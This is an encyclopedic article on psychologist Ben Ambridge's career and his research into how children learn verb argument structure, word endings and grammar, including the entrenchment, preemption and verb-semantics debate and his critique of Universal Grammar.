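# Ben Ambridge: career, research on how children learn grammar, and writing on large language models

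## Who is Ben Ambridge, and what has the career consisted of?

Ben Ambridge is a professor of psychology at the University of Manchester who studies how children learn the grammar of their first language. He has also co-written a textbook, set up a research journal and published three popular books on psychology. In a 2024 paper with Liam Blything, he entered the debate over whether large language models (neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word) do better than linguists' theories of grammar.

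Most of Ambridge's experiments concern one kind of mistake and how children stop making it. A young child may say "\*He giggled me" instead of "He made me giggle", or "\*I sitted down" instead of "I sat down". (Linguists put an asterisk before a sentence that speakers reject.) Both examples come from Ambridge's University of Manchester profile, which also lists thirteen languages besides English in which he has studied such problems, including Hebrew, Balinese and the Mayan language K'iche'.

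### The problem and its vocabulary

Verbs differ in the sentences they allow. English speakers can say "The ball rolled" and also "Someone rolled the ball", so *roll* works with one participant or with two. *Giggle* works only with one, as in "She giggled". The pattern of participants that a verb can take is called its verb argument structure. A child who has noticed that many verbs behave like *roll* may then say "\*He giggled me". This is an overgeneralization error, which means extending a pattern to a word that does not allow it. Children can make the same sort of error with word endings, as in "\*I sitted down".

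Adults reject these errors, yet they also use verbs in ways they have not heard from other people. *The formation and restriction of linguistic generalizations*, a conference abstract from Ambridge's years at the University of Liverpool, contrasts "\*She giggled me" with "She sneezed the napkin off the table". Both sentences use the verb creatively, but adults reject only the first. A theory therefore has to explain how children come to produce sentences they have never heard and how they learn that some of those sentences are wrong. According to the abstract, the theory should also explain why children make more errors with some constructions than with others.

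Recordings of children talking are of limited help here because a child may not say *giggle* for months. Ambridge has therefore relied heavily on acceptability judgments, in which a participant hears a sentence such as "\*He giggled me" and rates on a scale how natural or grammatical it sounds. The scale lets researchers study why one bad sentence sounds worse than another, and they can give the same task to children and adults.

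Researchers disagree about what knowledge and abilities children use to learn grammar. Another common error, "\*What he doesn't like?" for "What doesn't he like?", shows the difference. Generativists think the child has formal categories such as subject and auxiliary (small verbs such as *does*, *can* and *is*) and a rule that puts the auxiliary before the subject in a question, but does not yet apply the rule reliably. They usually hold that some grammatical knowledge is inborn. Constructivists think children use general learning abilities to build their grammar from the speech they hear. On this view, the child has often heard "he doesn't like" as a run of words and has put "what" in front of it. Ambridge is a constructivist, though his view of what children store has changed over the years.

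### Education and posts

Ambridge's Manchester profile, his own web pages and his publishers' biographies do not mention a first degree. His earliest research paper is *The Structure of Working Memory From 4 to 15 Years of Age* (Gathercole, Pickering and colleagues, 2004), which lists him as the third of four authors, at the University of Bristol. The researchers tested over 700 children at five schools in southwest England to find out whether a well-known model of adult short-term memory also holds for children. The model has three parts: a store for speech sounds, a store for visual and spatial material, and a "central executive" that controls attention and processing.

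Each child took up to nine short tests over three sessions, such as repeating a list of digits, repeating one backwards, or copying a sequence of taps on wooden blocks. In most tests, the tester lengthened the sequences until the child could no longer keep up. From the age of six, the scores fitted a pattern of three distinct but correlated abilities, as the model predicts. The four- and five-year-olds did not take three of the tests because they were too hard, so the study provides less evidence about whether the structure is present before the age of six. Ambridge's later publications are not about working memory, but he continued to test large numbers of children on graded measures.

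His PhD, from the University of Manchester, also dates from 2004, so he presumably did the work at Bristol first and it took some time to be published. Ambridge's *Publications* page gives the thesis title as *Experimental investigations of the formation and restriction of abstract grammatical constructions in young children*. The thesis was already about the problem raised by the giggling sentences, which is how children arrive at a general pattern and what stops them from taking it too far.

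*Ben Ambridge, Ph.D*, a page on the user-edited academic genealogy site Neurotree, lists three supervisors: Elena Lieven, Anna Theakston and Michael Tomasello. Such sites can be wrong, but the papers that followed are consistent with the list. In 2006 Ambridge published a paper with all three on how the spacing of practice affects children's learning of a grammatical construction. A Max Planck Society record that lists Ambridge, Lieven and Tomasello together also places Ambridge at the Max Planck Child Study Centre in Manchester. Lieven directed the centre, which belonged to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig.

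Ambridge then moved to the University of Liverpool. No source gives the date of his appointment, but author notes and biographies show roughly when he held each rank. He was a lecturer when his textbook with Lieven appeared in 2011 (World of Books' *Books by Ben Ambridge (Dr, University of Liverpool)*) and a senior lecturer shortly before his first popular book came out in 2014 (RSA's *Dr Ben Ambridge*). By the time his second popular book was in paperback, after 2017, he was a reader, the British rank just below professor (Profile Books' *Ben Ambridge*). LuCiD's *Seminars, News, Events & Blog* (2021), a research centre newsletter, refers to him as professor in August of that year. MASSOLIT's *Prof. Ben Ambridge*, which cites a paper from 2022, gives his full title as Professor of Psychological Sciences.

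Ambridge must have returned to Manchester soon afterwards, in 2022 or very close to it. An older version of the publication list is already headed "University of Manchester" and includes nothing later than 2022.

### Collaborators and research centres

Ambridge has worked with the same few people for two decades, and each of them is a co-author on a recognisable part of the work, although publication lists seldom show who did what.

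Lieven is best known for research on recordings of children's everyday speech. She co-wrote the textbook, and she and Julian Pine worked with Ambridge on a 2014 critique of Universal Grammar, the proposed inborn knowledge of grammar that all children share. Ambridge was also one of the four editors of a 2020 book marking Lieven's contribution to the field, according to LuCiD.

Pine, a professor at Liverpool, has been Ambridge's most constant collaborator in the verb research. Pine co-authored the main series of judgment studies from 2008 onwards, as well as studies of how children learn word endings in Finnish, Japanese and Lithuanian. According to his University of Liverpool profile, he is interested in how children learn words and how to combine them into sentences.

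Ambridge's work with Caroline Rowland was at first about questions. Rowland's doctoral thesis, *The grammatical acquisition of wh-questions in early English multi-word speech* (2000), was on how children learn to ask questions that begin with words such as *what* and *where*. She and Ambridge published experiments on errors in such questions in 2006, on negative questions in 2009, and, in 2020, on whether training can teach children a complex type of yes/no question. Rowland also co-wrote most of the verb studies from Ambridge's Liverpool years.

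Theakston was Ambridge's supervisor and then a colleague. They have worked together on questions, word endings and a 2015 review of how the frequency of words and phrases affects learning. Colin Bannard has written with Ambridge since 2015, mostly papers with a heavy statistical or computational component. In one, from 2018, they reanalysed four earlier sets of data on verb errors and combined the results. In another, from 2020, they tested a computational model against judgments in five languages as part of CLASS, Ambridge's project for the European Research Council.

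Much of this collaboration took place through LuCiD, the International Centre for Language and Communicative Development. The centre started in 2014 across the universities of Manchester, Liverpool and Lancaster, with a five-year grant from the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder. Lieven was its first director, and Pine now directs it with Theakston as co-director.

Ambridge led two strands of research in LuCiD's first phase, according to its *A bit about Ben Ambridge*. One traced how English-speaking children move from knowledge tied to particular words to a general pattern for asking questions. The other looked at case marking in Polish and Finnish, where noun endings show who did something and to whom, so speakers can change the word order much more freely than in English. A child who relies on word order will therefore sometimes mistake one for the other. Ambridge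 later led a project testing whether the way people use language in conversation can explain constraints that many linguists attribute to inborn grammar. As part of that project, in 2025 he published a set of nine rating studies on how people interpret pronouns, with Ryan P. Blything, Theakston and Silke Brandt.

On 1 September 2025, Ambridge and Theakston started another centre at Manchester, the Centre for Language, Communication and Developmental Psychology (LCD-PSY), as joint principal investigators. Its scope is wider than the name of the older centre, LuCiD, suggests for that centre. Its members include specialists in speech and language therapy and in children's moral reasoning, according to the Manchester Child Study Centre's staff list, *People*.

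### A journal that ignores novelty

In October 2020, Ambridge announced a new journal on the LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists (*Language Development Research*, 2020). The journal would charge neither readers nor authors, its editorial board would run it without a commercial owner, and authors would have to share their materials, data and analysis code. It opened for submissions on 5 November. LuCiD's *Seminars, News, Events & Blog* (2022) describes Ambridge as a co-founder.

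Ambridge's *Language Development Research Editorial* (2021) commits the journal to its most unusual rule, which is to accept any relevant paper that meets its standard of rigour, "without regard to the perceived novelty or importance of the findings". The editorial gives two reasons. The first is publication bias. If journals prefer striking results, studies that find no effect go unpublished, and the published record makes an effect look more solid than it is. The second is that this preference gives researchers a motive to try one analysis after another until they find something publishable.

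Ambridge's group has used the rule. In *Uninversion error in English-speaking children's wh-questions* (2023), he, Theakston, Bannard and four others got 67 children, aged between three and nearly five, to ask questions, and counted errors such as "\*Who he can draw?" If children assemble questions from runs of words they have heard, these errors should be more common when they contain word pairs that children often hear. The team preregistered this prediction, and the data did not support it. The result was awkward for them because the prediction comes from constructivist theory, and because several of them had published an analysis of children's spontaneous speech in 2021 that did link errors to familiar multiword sequences. A journal that preferred clear-cut results might well have rejected the paper.

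Patricia Brooks and Vera Kempe now edit the journal, according to the *Language Development Research* page of IASCL, the international association for child language research. Carnegie Mellon University Libraries publish it, and it has become the official journal of TalkBank, a shared archive of recorded speech. Ambridge has continued to teach open-science methods, which a workshop description on his website calls "just Science." The workshop, held at a 2024 summer school in Nijmegen, took researchers from programming a small study through to registering the analysis and plotting the data.

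### ACCLAIM, a proposal for 115 languages

Ambridge's most ambitious project, ACCLAIM (Assessing Computational models of the Cross-Linguistic Acquisition of Inflectional Morphology), is still only a plan, as far as outsiders can tell. Inflectional morphology is the way words change form to suit the sentence, as in *play*, *plays* and *played*. English has little of it, but a Polish or Finnish verb has many more forms, and children have to learn which one goes with which person and tense.

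According to the University of Manchester's *ACCLAIM* page, the idea is to test rival theories against each other. Researchers would first collect children's errors and correct forms in as many different kinds of language as possible. They would also find out how adults inflect rare and invented words, which nobody can do from memory. They would then turn each theory into a working computer model and compare how well the models reproduce both sets of results. The range of languages matters because a model that does well on English may have succeeded only because English inflection is so simple. Ambridge and his colleagues had already tried the approach on a small scale, with a neural network model of verb endings in Polish and Finnish published in 2019.

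Researchers who between them study 115 languages have agreed in principle to take part in ACCLAIM. The languages come from 26 families and include some isolates, which have no known relatives. The funding application was for 10,000 euros for each of 50 language teams, half a million in all, plus the salaries of three postdoctoral researchers, one of whom would build the models. The page lists the application as submitted but gives no result, and it mentions a fallback in which teams would contribute at their own expense. The Manchester profile lists LCD-PSY as Ambridge's only active project, so there is no sign that ACCLAIM has been funded.

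### Books, columns and talks

Ambridge's popular writing began with "Why Can't We Talk to the Animals?", an article he entered in a science writing competition run by the *Guardian* and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Profile Books calls him a recipient of the prize. The RSA and his American publisher, in Penguin Random House's *Ben Ambridge*, say only that the article made the 2012 shortlist. He was probably shortlisted but didn't win, since two biographies would be unlikely to play down a win.

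Ambridge's first book, *Psy-Q: You Know Your IQ – Now Test Your Psychological Intelligence* (2014), had the working title *Psychoddities*. The second, *Are You Smarter Than a Chimpanzee?* (2017), compares human minds with those of other animals. Both teach psychology through tests, games, illusions and quizzes, so readers can try things themselves as well as learn how other people did. Ambridge's research uses a somewhat similar approach, asking people to judge sentences. According to Pan Macmillan's *Ben Ambridge*, the two books have sold over 100,000 copies in sixteen language editions.

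In the third, *The Stories of Your Life* (2024), Ambridge drops the theme of psychological testing and makes a much bigger claim than any in his research papers. He argues that people have reduced human experience to eight basic stories, and that the odd behaviour of individuals, organisations and countries makes sense once you see which story they are following.

The first two books led to regular columns in the *Observer* and the *Big Issue*, and to talks at Google and the Royal Institution. Ambridge's TEDx talk "Nine Myths About Psychology" has had more than three million views. In 2018 he recorded two talks for the website Serious Science, one on how children acquire language and one on the two rival theories of how they do it. In 2021 he presented five short films on language milestones for Tiny Happy People, a BBC service for parents of young children.

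## How do children learn which verbs fit which sentences?

Children who say "\*Someone laughed the man" eventually stop, even though parents seldom correct their grammar. Correction could not explain everything, because people also reject the pattern with verbs they have never misused, including verbs an experimenter has just made up. Children also can't rule out every combination of verb and sentence they haven't heard, because many are acceptable. They have to work out which ones are ungrammatical and which they just haven't come across. Linguists have called this a learnability paradox, and there are three main proposals for how children resolve it.

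The entrenchment hypothesis, which Martin Braine and Patricia Brooks put forward in 1995, is based on how often children hear a verb. They often hear "laugh" in sentences such as "The man laughed", "Don't laugh" and "You made me laugh", but almost never in a transitive causative (a sentence in which the subject directly causes the event, such as "Someone rolled the ball"). The more they hear "laugh" in other sentences, the stronger their evidence against "\*Someone laughed the man", since they would surely have heard it by now if it were possible. "Roll" is common too, but children do hear "rolled the ball", so they have no such evidence against it. "\*Someone giggled the man" should sound slightly better than "\*Someone laughed the man", because "giggle" is rarer.

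Adele Goldberg, a linguist at Princeton University, developed the idea of statistical preemption, in which hearing a sentence makes an alternative less acceptable only if the two have the same meaning. "Someone made the man laugh" is a periphrastic causative, which expresses causation with "make". Each time children hear it where they might have expected "\*Someone laughed the man", the second sentence becomes less acceptable. "The man laughed" doesn't have this effect because it does not mention anyone causing the laughter. With "roll", children mostly hear "rolled the ball" and seldom "made the ball roll", so they come to prefer the transitive causative.

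According to the verb semantics hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Steven Pinker, children use a verb's meaning to work out which sentences it fits. The transitive causative, as in "She rolled the ball", suits direct causation. Pushing a ball makes it roll, but a joke can only prompt a man to laugh, and he still does the laughing himself, so "The joke laughed the man" sounds wrong. When a child has just met a verb, she can infer a good deal about its use from its meaning but very little from its frequency.

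### Putting a number on preemption

To test preemption, researchers need to measure how strongly a verb is associated with one construction rather than its competitor. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Transitive causative | Periphrastic causative with "make" |
|---|---|---|
| "laugh" | 2 | 40 |
| all other verbs | 9,998 | 960 |

The simplest measure is the proportion of causative uses of "laugh" that have "make", which is 40/42, or about 0.95. But this doesn't account for how common the two constructions are overall. Only 1,000 of the 11,000 sentences have "make", so if "laugh" were an average verb, about 3.8 of its 42 uses would have it. The chi-square statistic takes this into account. For each of the four cells, one squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results add up to about 379.

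If "laugh" had instead appeared 21 times in each construction, with the column totals unchanged, the ratio would be 0.5, which looks neutral. But the chi-square would still be about 85, because 21 uses with "make" is more than five times the expected number.

Ambridge and Blything (2024) explain in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics* that Ambridge's studies use the log of the chi-square value, which stops a few very large values from dominating the analysis. A chi-square of 379 becomes about 5.9. The score is negative when the verb appears less often than expected in the type of sentence that people are rating, so "laugh" would get −5.9 for the transitive causative.

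Real counts are more lopsided. Ambridge, Maitreyee and colleagues (2020) report in *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* that "giggle" occurred 7 times with "make" (the periphrastic causative) and never as a transitive causative. The other verbs in the count had 3,676 periphrastic causatives and 468,636 transitive ones. "Giggle" also had 649 non-causative uses, which go into the entrenchment score.

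### Meaning, frequency and the trouble with separating them

In *The effect of verb semantic class and verb frequency (entrenchment)* (2008), Ambridge, Pine and colleagues tested meaning and frequency in a single experiment. Adults and children aged 5–6 and 9–10 rated correct sentences and overgeneralized transitive causatives on a five-point scale. The verbs came from three of Pinker's classes: directed motion ("fall", "tumble"), going out of existence ("disappear", "vanish") and expressing emotion ("laugh", "giggle"). Each class had a common verb, a rarer one and an invented one.

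Meaning mattered even for the invented verbs. People's preference for the correct sentence was greatest when the new verb described a way of expressing emotion, the class furthest from direct causation. Frequency can't easily explain this, since nobody had heard these verbs outside the experiment. The preference was also greater in older children than in younger ones, as expected if children take time to work out what kinds of meaning a construction allows. Ambridge, Pine and Rowland (2011), in *Children use verb semantics to retreat from overgeneralization errors*, tested another set of novel verbs and again concluded that children use meaning.

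All three age groups also preferred the correct sentence most strongly for common verbs, less strongly for rare ones and least for invented ones. Ambridge and his co-authors took this as support for entrenchment, but it fits preemption about equally well, because verbs that people hear often are usually also heard often with "make".

Attempts to separate preemption from entrenchment produced conflicting results. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), Ambridge, Amy Bidgood and four others found no sign of preemption at any age. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015) found that a verb's frequency did not predict ratings when speakers had no agreed alternative way of phrasing the sentence. This result favours preemption, because entrenchment should make a common verb sound worse than a rare one in an unfamiliar construction whether or not there is an alternative.

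In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) suspected that the measures were partly responsible. Earlier studies had used raw frequencies in the favoured construction, which the team replaced with chi-square scores before reanalysing the data. For errors like "\*She poured the cup with water", preemption and entrenchment now each predicted the ratings in nearly every analysis that tested it alone. But the two scores were so closely correlated that the analyses could rarely show which one explained the ratings.

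Verbs with "un-" help avoid this problem. English speakers say "unwrap" but not "\*unsqueeze". Under entrenchment, they would learn to reject "\*unsqueeze" from hearing "squeeze", whereas under preemption they would learn it from hearing a different word with the right meaning, such as "release". How often people say "squeeze" has little to do with how often they say "release", so the researchers could estimate the two effects separately. They reanalysed two earlier studies of "un-" verbs, ran a larger replication with adults, and found both effects. They found both again when they pooled the results across studies in a meta-analysis, and preemption appeared to grow stronger with age.

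The data from children are less clear. In Ambridge's *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations* (2013), nine- and ten-year-olds showed some effect of both frequency measures, but entrenchment was detectable only among marginal forms that a few people use, such as "unbandage". Five- and six-year-olds were sensitive to the verbs' meanings but showed neither frequency effect. Ryan P. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven wondered whether rating sentences was too hard for them. For *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization* (2014), they therefore asked children as young as three to describe actions being reversed, and concluded from the descriptions that young children use frequency too.

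### The same test in five languages

Nearly all of this evidence came from English, which is unusual in how little it uses word forms to mark causation. Ambridge used the CLASS project (Cross-Linguistic Acquisition of Sentence Structure), funded by a European Research Council Consolidator Grant, to test whether the explanations hold more widely. The original plan, recorded in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, also included Turkish, but the project ended up covering only English, Hindi, Hebrew, Japanese and K'iche'.

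All five languages have a causative with an explicit marker, like English "make" or the Japanese suffix "-(s)ase", and a more compact one, like English "Someone broke the truck". In each language, some verbs don't fit well with one or the other. The 2020 study had 720 participants. For each language, 48 children aged 5–6, 48 aged 9–10 and 48 adults rated both causatives for 60 verbs. Each person rated half of the 120 sentences, because the full set would have been too many for a young child. They played a game in which a toy dog was learning to speak. They chose a green counter for a good sentence or a red one for a bad sentence, and put it on a scale of smiley faces.

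Another 20 adults per language rated the verbs' meanings after watching cartoons. In one cartoon, a truck appeared on a stage, the curtains closed, there was a crash, and the curtains opened on a broken truck. The researchers hid the cause because showing a hammer blow would make the causation look more direct than showing poor maintenance would. The adults judged how far the causing and the breaking merged into a single event. If the semantics hypothesis is right, verbs with high scores should suit the compact causative.

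In English, Hebrew, Hindi and Japanese, this score predicted which causative form people preferred at all three ages. Ratings from speakers of one language also predicted preferences in another. Japanese speakers' ratings of the events correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' sentence preferences, slightly better than English speakers' own ratings did (0.82). People therefore seem to agree on which events have direct causes, even when their languages express those events differently. However, most participants had some exposure to English or Spanish, so the groups were not entirely independent.

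Frequency predicted the preferences in the same four languages, but the researchers again had difficulty separating preemption from entrenchment. The two scores overlapped so much that they had to abandon their preregistered statistical method. When they put both scores into the same analysis, preemption was significant in 13 cases and entrenchment in 10, but the two were never significant together.

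K'iche' was the exception, as neither verb frequency nor the merging score predicted preferences. The researchers combined every text they could find, from oral histories to recordings of parents and children, but still had too few examples of the verbs to measure their frequency. That explains the missing frequency effects but not the merging score's failure, especially since K'iche' speakers' ratings of the events did predict preferences in the other four languages. Three related measures of meaning did better in K'iche', so the problem may be with the merging score itself.

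### Invented languages pull preemption and entrenchment apart

More data from real languages would probably not have settled this, because the overlap is present in the language speakers hear. So the CLASS team made up languages in which they could control every sentence. In *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge describe an experiment in which 80 adults learned to talk like Freddie the frog. Freddie's sentences had a verb followed by "gos" or "kem". Learners heard "chila" (bounce) 64 times, always with "gos", and "tombat" (roll) 64 times, always with "kem". They heard "coomo" (drop) 32 times with each.

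The meaning of the two particles varied. In half of the design, "gos" meant that someone acted on the object ("he dropped the ball") and "kem" meant that the object moved by itself ("the ball dropped"). "Chila gos" could not replace "chila kem" in this version, so any reluctance to accept "chila kem" had to come from entrenchment. In the preemption version, "kem" meant something like "he made the ball drop", so the two particles were competing ways to express nearly the same thing.

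Learners then rated "chila kem", which they had never heard, and "panjol kem", whose verb (spin) was missing from the training. If they had learned a restriction on "chila", they should like "chila kem" less than "panjol kem". In the preemption version they did, with a Bayes factor of 139. A Bayes factor measures how strongly data favour a hypothesis over the absence of an effect, and anything above 3 counts as substantial evidence for the hypothesis. In the entrenchment version the Bayes factor was 0.09, which is substantial evidence that there was no effect.

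The team adapted the design for children by replacing verbs with animal names such as "squeako" and "oinko". In the entrenchment version, one marker went with a single animal and the other with a crowd. According to *General notes on update* (2019), which preregisters the revised study, the team dropped the first version after early data suggested that its extra features made the test too weak.

*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara, Wonnacott and colleagues, 2025) reports five such studies with adults and children. There was evidence of preemption in all five, evidence of entrenchment in none, and evidence against entrenchment in three. Earlier findings by Perek and Goldberg (2017) point the same way. Their learners extended new verbs to whichever construction best expressed the message, even when they had heard each verb in only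 one construction.

This seems to contradict the 2018 paper, which found that both effects were reliable. But in 2018 the researchers had to estimate from a corpus what speakers had heard, and to decide which words compete with "\*unsqueeze". If they missed or miscounted a competitor, some of the influence of preemption could have shown up as an effect of the verb's overall frequency. An invented language has no competitors to miss, so the 2025 result is better evidence about the mechanism. It is not conclusive, because 192 training sentences are very few compared with years of hearing "laugh", and entrenchment might build up too slowly for an experiment to detect. The papers also disagree less than their titles suggest, because the 2018 researchers already doubted that entrenchment or preemption was a mechanism in its own right, and thought that both effects probably arise as people learn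 to express what they mean.

### A model that learns from its errors

Ambridge has used computational models to try to show how that could happen. In 2016 he and Ryan P. Blything published a connectionist model (a small neural network) of English datives, the choice between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her". For CLASS he used an even simpler model, based on discriminative learning, that learns which cues predict which outcomes by correcting its errors. Its learning rule is closely related to one that psychologists devised to explain how rats learn associations.

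The 2020 version has 60 cues for the identity of the verb, one for whether the sentence expresses causation, and four for the verb's meaning, taken from the adults' ratings. The outcomes are the compact causative, the explicit causative and "other", and each cue has a connection to each outcome. After every sentence, the rule adjusts each connection in proportion to the error (the correct value minus the predicted one) multiplied by how active the cue was. "The man boiled the water" therefore strengthens the links from "boil" and causation to the compact causative and weakens their links to the explicit causative ("made the water boil"), which is preemption. "The water boiled" strengthens the link from "boil" to "other" and weakens its links to both causatives, which is entrenchment. However, the model soon learns that a causative meaning goes with one of the two causatives, and "other" then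 hardly competes with them, which gives a reason for entrenchment to fade as learning goes on.

The researchers trained the model on sentences sampled from each corpus, without showing it any human ratings, then switched on the causation cue and compared its preferences with people's. The correlations were around 0.75 in every language except K'iche', where they were close to zero. CORDIS's *Cross-Linguistic Acquisition of Sentence Structure*, the project's last periodic report, reports around 0.8 for the models in general. The English, Hebrew and Japanese models also went through a short phase of preferring the equivalent of "\*Someone laughed the boy", much as children do. In *Testing a computational model of causative overgeneralizations*, Ambridge, Doherty and colleagues (2022) later tested the model against what children say as well as how they rate sentences.

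In a harder test, the model was trained on 30 verbs and tested on the other 30, and the correlation fell to around 0.50. The identity cue for a new verb carries no information, so this figure shows roughly how well the model can do using meaning alone. Much of the rest of its success must come from having seen how each verb is used.

The periodic report concludes that there seems to be a paradox only if we imagine children testing hypotheses about grammar. This is persuasive for how children choose between two constructions, but the model starts with both already in place. Children have to discover them, and on the radical exemplar model that Ambridge proposed in the same year, speakers do not store such abstractions at all. The researchers also chose the four aspects of meaning for their relevance to causatives, took the values from adults, and checked samples of the English and Hindi sentences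 by hand to decide which counted. Ambridge and Blything later listed this preparation as a weakness of such models when they tested a large language model on the 2020 sentences.

### Word endings

Frequency and meaning also affect how children learn word endings. In Hindi, the marker "ne" is required on the subject of some past-tense sentences and is optional or wrong in others. CORDIS reports that children and adults learn which verbs tend to occur with "ne", and also associate it with deliberate actions. In Japanese, "ga" marks the one who acts and "o" the one acted on, and children's success depends partly on how often they have heard a particular noun with each marker. They have particular trouble when the order is reversed, as in "cat-o dog-ga chased", which means that the dog chased the cat. *Why learners privilege word-order over case-marking* (2025), by Kolak, Ambridge and seven others,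 combines a meta-analysis across languages with new data from Estonian, Finnish and Polish, and uses a discriminative learning model to explain why learners trust word order over endings. In such a model, learners correct their errors and come to rely on whichever of the two cues better predicts who did what in the speech they hear.

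## Is grammar inborn, abstract or built from remembered examples?

The verb experiments do not settle where sentence types come from or what form they take in memory. Ambridge has consistently opposed the idea that grammar is inborn. In 2019 he also argued that speakers store no general patterns, but a year later he withdrew part of that claim.

### Two theories, one set of results

Ambridge and Lieven's textbook, *Child Language Acquisition: Contrasting Theoretical Approaches* (2011), evaluates generativist and constructivist accounts against the same evidence. Ambridge later based part of a summer-school course on it. He used the book's method more briefly in an encyclopedia article, for example when discussing plurals.

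In 1958 Jean Berko-Gleason showed children a picture of a made-up creature and told them it was a "wug". She then showed them two and let them finish the sentence "There are two…" Ambridge (2024), in *Language Acquisition*, reports that 97% of children aged five and over said "wugs", but only 76% of younger ones did. With "tass" and "gutch", only 30–40% got the plural right, whatever their age. Generativists take the success with "wug" as evidence that children have a rule for adding "-s". Constructivists argue that children work by analogy, which would explain why they did better with "wug" than with "gutch", since "wug" sounds like "bug", "hug" and "mug", while "gutch" sounds like few words besides "crutch". These figures alone can't settle the debate, because "gutch" also takes the longer ending "-es", which could be harder to learn under either theory.

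### The case against Universal Grammar

In *Child language acquisition: Why universal grammar doesn't help*, Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) asked whether inborn grammar would help a child who had it, rather than comparing the two camps. They use "Universal Grammar" to mean inborn categories such as noun and verb, inborn principles, and inborn "parameters" (settings for features such as word order). They do not mean the mere ability to learn a language, which they write that humans obviously have, just as they have "universal baseball".

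Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every account, including generativist ones, has to give children some general ways of learning, such as grouping words that turn up in similar places.
2. It is worth adding an inborn piece of grammar to these only if it makes the child's task easier.
3. To make the task easier, it has to meet three conditions. Children must be able to recognise examples of it in the speech they hear. It must not lead them to wrong conclusions in some languages. And it must do something that general learning does not already do. The authors call the corresponding failures linking, inadequate data coverage and redundancy.
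4. Every proposal they examined, across five areas of grammar, fails on at least one count.

They conclude that no existing proposal would help a learner. This is weaker than saying that Universal Grammar does not exist, because a future proposal could meet all three conditions.

Linguists define nouns and verbs circularly. "Situation" is a noun because it goes where other nouns go, as in "the ___ is". This doesn't help a child who doesn't know any nouns yet. Pinker proposed in 1984 that children are born with the categories and with some rules for getting started: names of people and things are nouns, and words for actions and changes of state are verbs. A child who hears "The dog bit the cat" while watching it happen can therefore label "dog" and "cat" as nouns and "bit" as a verb. When she later hears "The situation justified the measures", she can tell that "situation" is a noun because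 it appears where "dog" did, even though it doesn't name a thing she can see.

Ambridge and colleagues agree that children use meaning and position in this way. But they argue that a child who has grouped words like this already has a usable category, and gains nothing by attaching an inborn label to it. Pinker's rules also cover only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and nobody has suggested how a child would recognise an example of an inborn category such as auxiliary or determiner (words like "the" and "a"). Languages also don't share a single set of categories. Japanese has two classes of adjective, one similar to nouns and the other to verbs, and linguists dispute whether Samoan and Makah distinguish nouns from verbs at all.

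Subjects and objects raise similar difficulties. Under Pinker's rules, the one who acts is the subject, but many languages, including Hindi, use different markings for the one who acts in different parts of the grammar. Pinker therefore treated the rule as a cue that other evidence can overrule. This stops the rule from misleading children, but they then have to learn from what they hear which marking goes where, so the rule helps them very little.

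The charge of redundancy depends on general learning being good enough, and the authors admit that no existing method of grouping words by position succeeds completely. They answer that generativists need such a method too. That is true, but an imperfect method might work better if the child knew in advance which categories to look for. Their better answer is the evidence from other languages that, apart from nouns, there may be no universal categories for the child to know.

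### What generativists said back

In *Evaluating learning-strategy components* (2014), Lisa Pearl, who builds computer models of language learning at the University of California, Irvine, agrees "completely" that anyone who proposes a component must show how it helps, and recommends using computer models to do so. A post on a reading group's blog, *some thoughts on ambridge et al in press* (2013), offers a candidate that might meet this requirement. It concerns "islands", the parts of a sentence that speakers cannot ask about, as in "\*What did you meet the man who lost?" Pearl and Jon Sprouse had described a strategy for learning about islands from speech. The strategy works only if the learner tracks, at one particular level of detail, the link between the question word and the gap it leaves, and it isn't obvious how a child would choose that level.

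A more hostile commentary also addressed islands. Ambridge and Goldberg had argued in 2008 that questions formed from islands sound wrong because the speaker treats the same material as both background and the point of the question. If so, children need no inborn principle, called subjacency, to rule them out. Schütze, Sprouse and Caponigro object in *Challenges for a theory of islands* (2015) that Ambridge, Pine and Lieven have not shown that the principle is redundant, because their alternative leaves out well-established restrictions on such questions.

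In *Explanatory adequacy is not enough*, Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2015) replied that the "fatal flaw" in most theories based on Universal Grammar is that they start from a description of adult knowledge in the terms of one linguistic theory, then assume, usually without explanation, that children can hear speech in those terms. This is a reasonable complaint about inborn nouns and verbs. It has less force against Pearl's example, which is part of a worked-out learning strategy, and it does not by itself explain the restrictions that Schütze and his co-authors have in mind.

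### A grammar with nothing in it but examples

So far Ambridge had argued against inborn categories, and most constructivists would have agreed with him. They think that children hear "I'm kicking it" and "I'm eating it", work out the pattern "I'm [ACTION]ing it", and eventually arrive at something as general as subject–verb–object. Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, rejected the general patterns as well. In his radical exemplar model, a speaker produces a new form like this:

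1. The speaker has stored the individual words and utterances that he or she has heard.
2. When the speaker needs a form that is not in the store, the stored examples count according to how similar they are to the target.
3. What counts as similar depends on the task. Sound matters for a past tense, and tiny details of pronunciation matter for recognising who is speaking.
4. The speaker makes the new form by analogy across these weighted examples, on the spot, without consulting or storing any rule.

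In Serious Science's *Language Acquisition in Children*, Ambridge describes an experimenter telling a child that a man likes to "gliss" and asking what he did yesterday. The child says "glissed". How likely children are to produce this form depends on how closely the new verb resembles verbs they already know, such as "miss". A rule that added "-ed" to any verb should apply equally well whatever the verb sounds like. Ambridge compares this with research on concepts, where psychologists once thought that people had a definition of "cat", then that they had an idealised cat, and then that they simply remembered the cats they had met. He thought the last view was probably dominant by then, and that language researchers needed to catch up.

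One of his two main arguments for the model was that nobody can state an abstraction that allows the right cases and excludes the wrong ones. A general rule for the past tense has to allow "netted" and "bet" but exclude "\*setted" and "\*jet". A general pattern for subject–verb–object sentences has to allow both "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" but exclude "\*John laughed Bill". Broad categories let in errors. Theorists can split them into narrower ones, but it is hard to say where they should stop before they have a separate category for each example.

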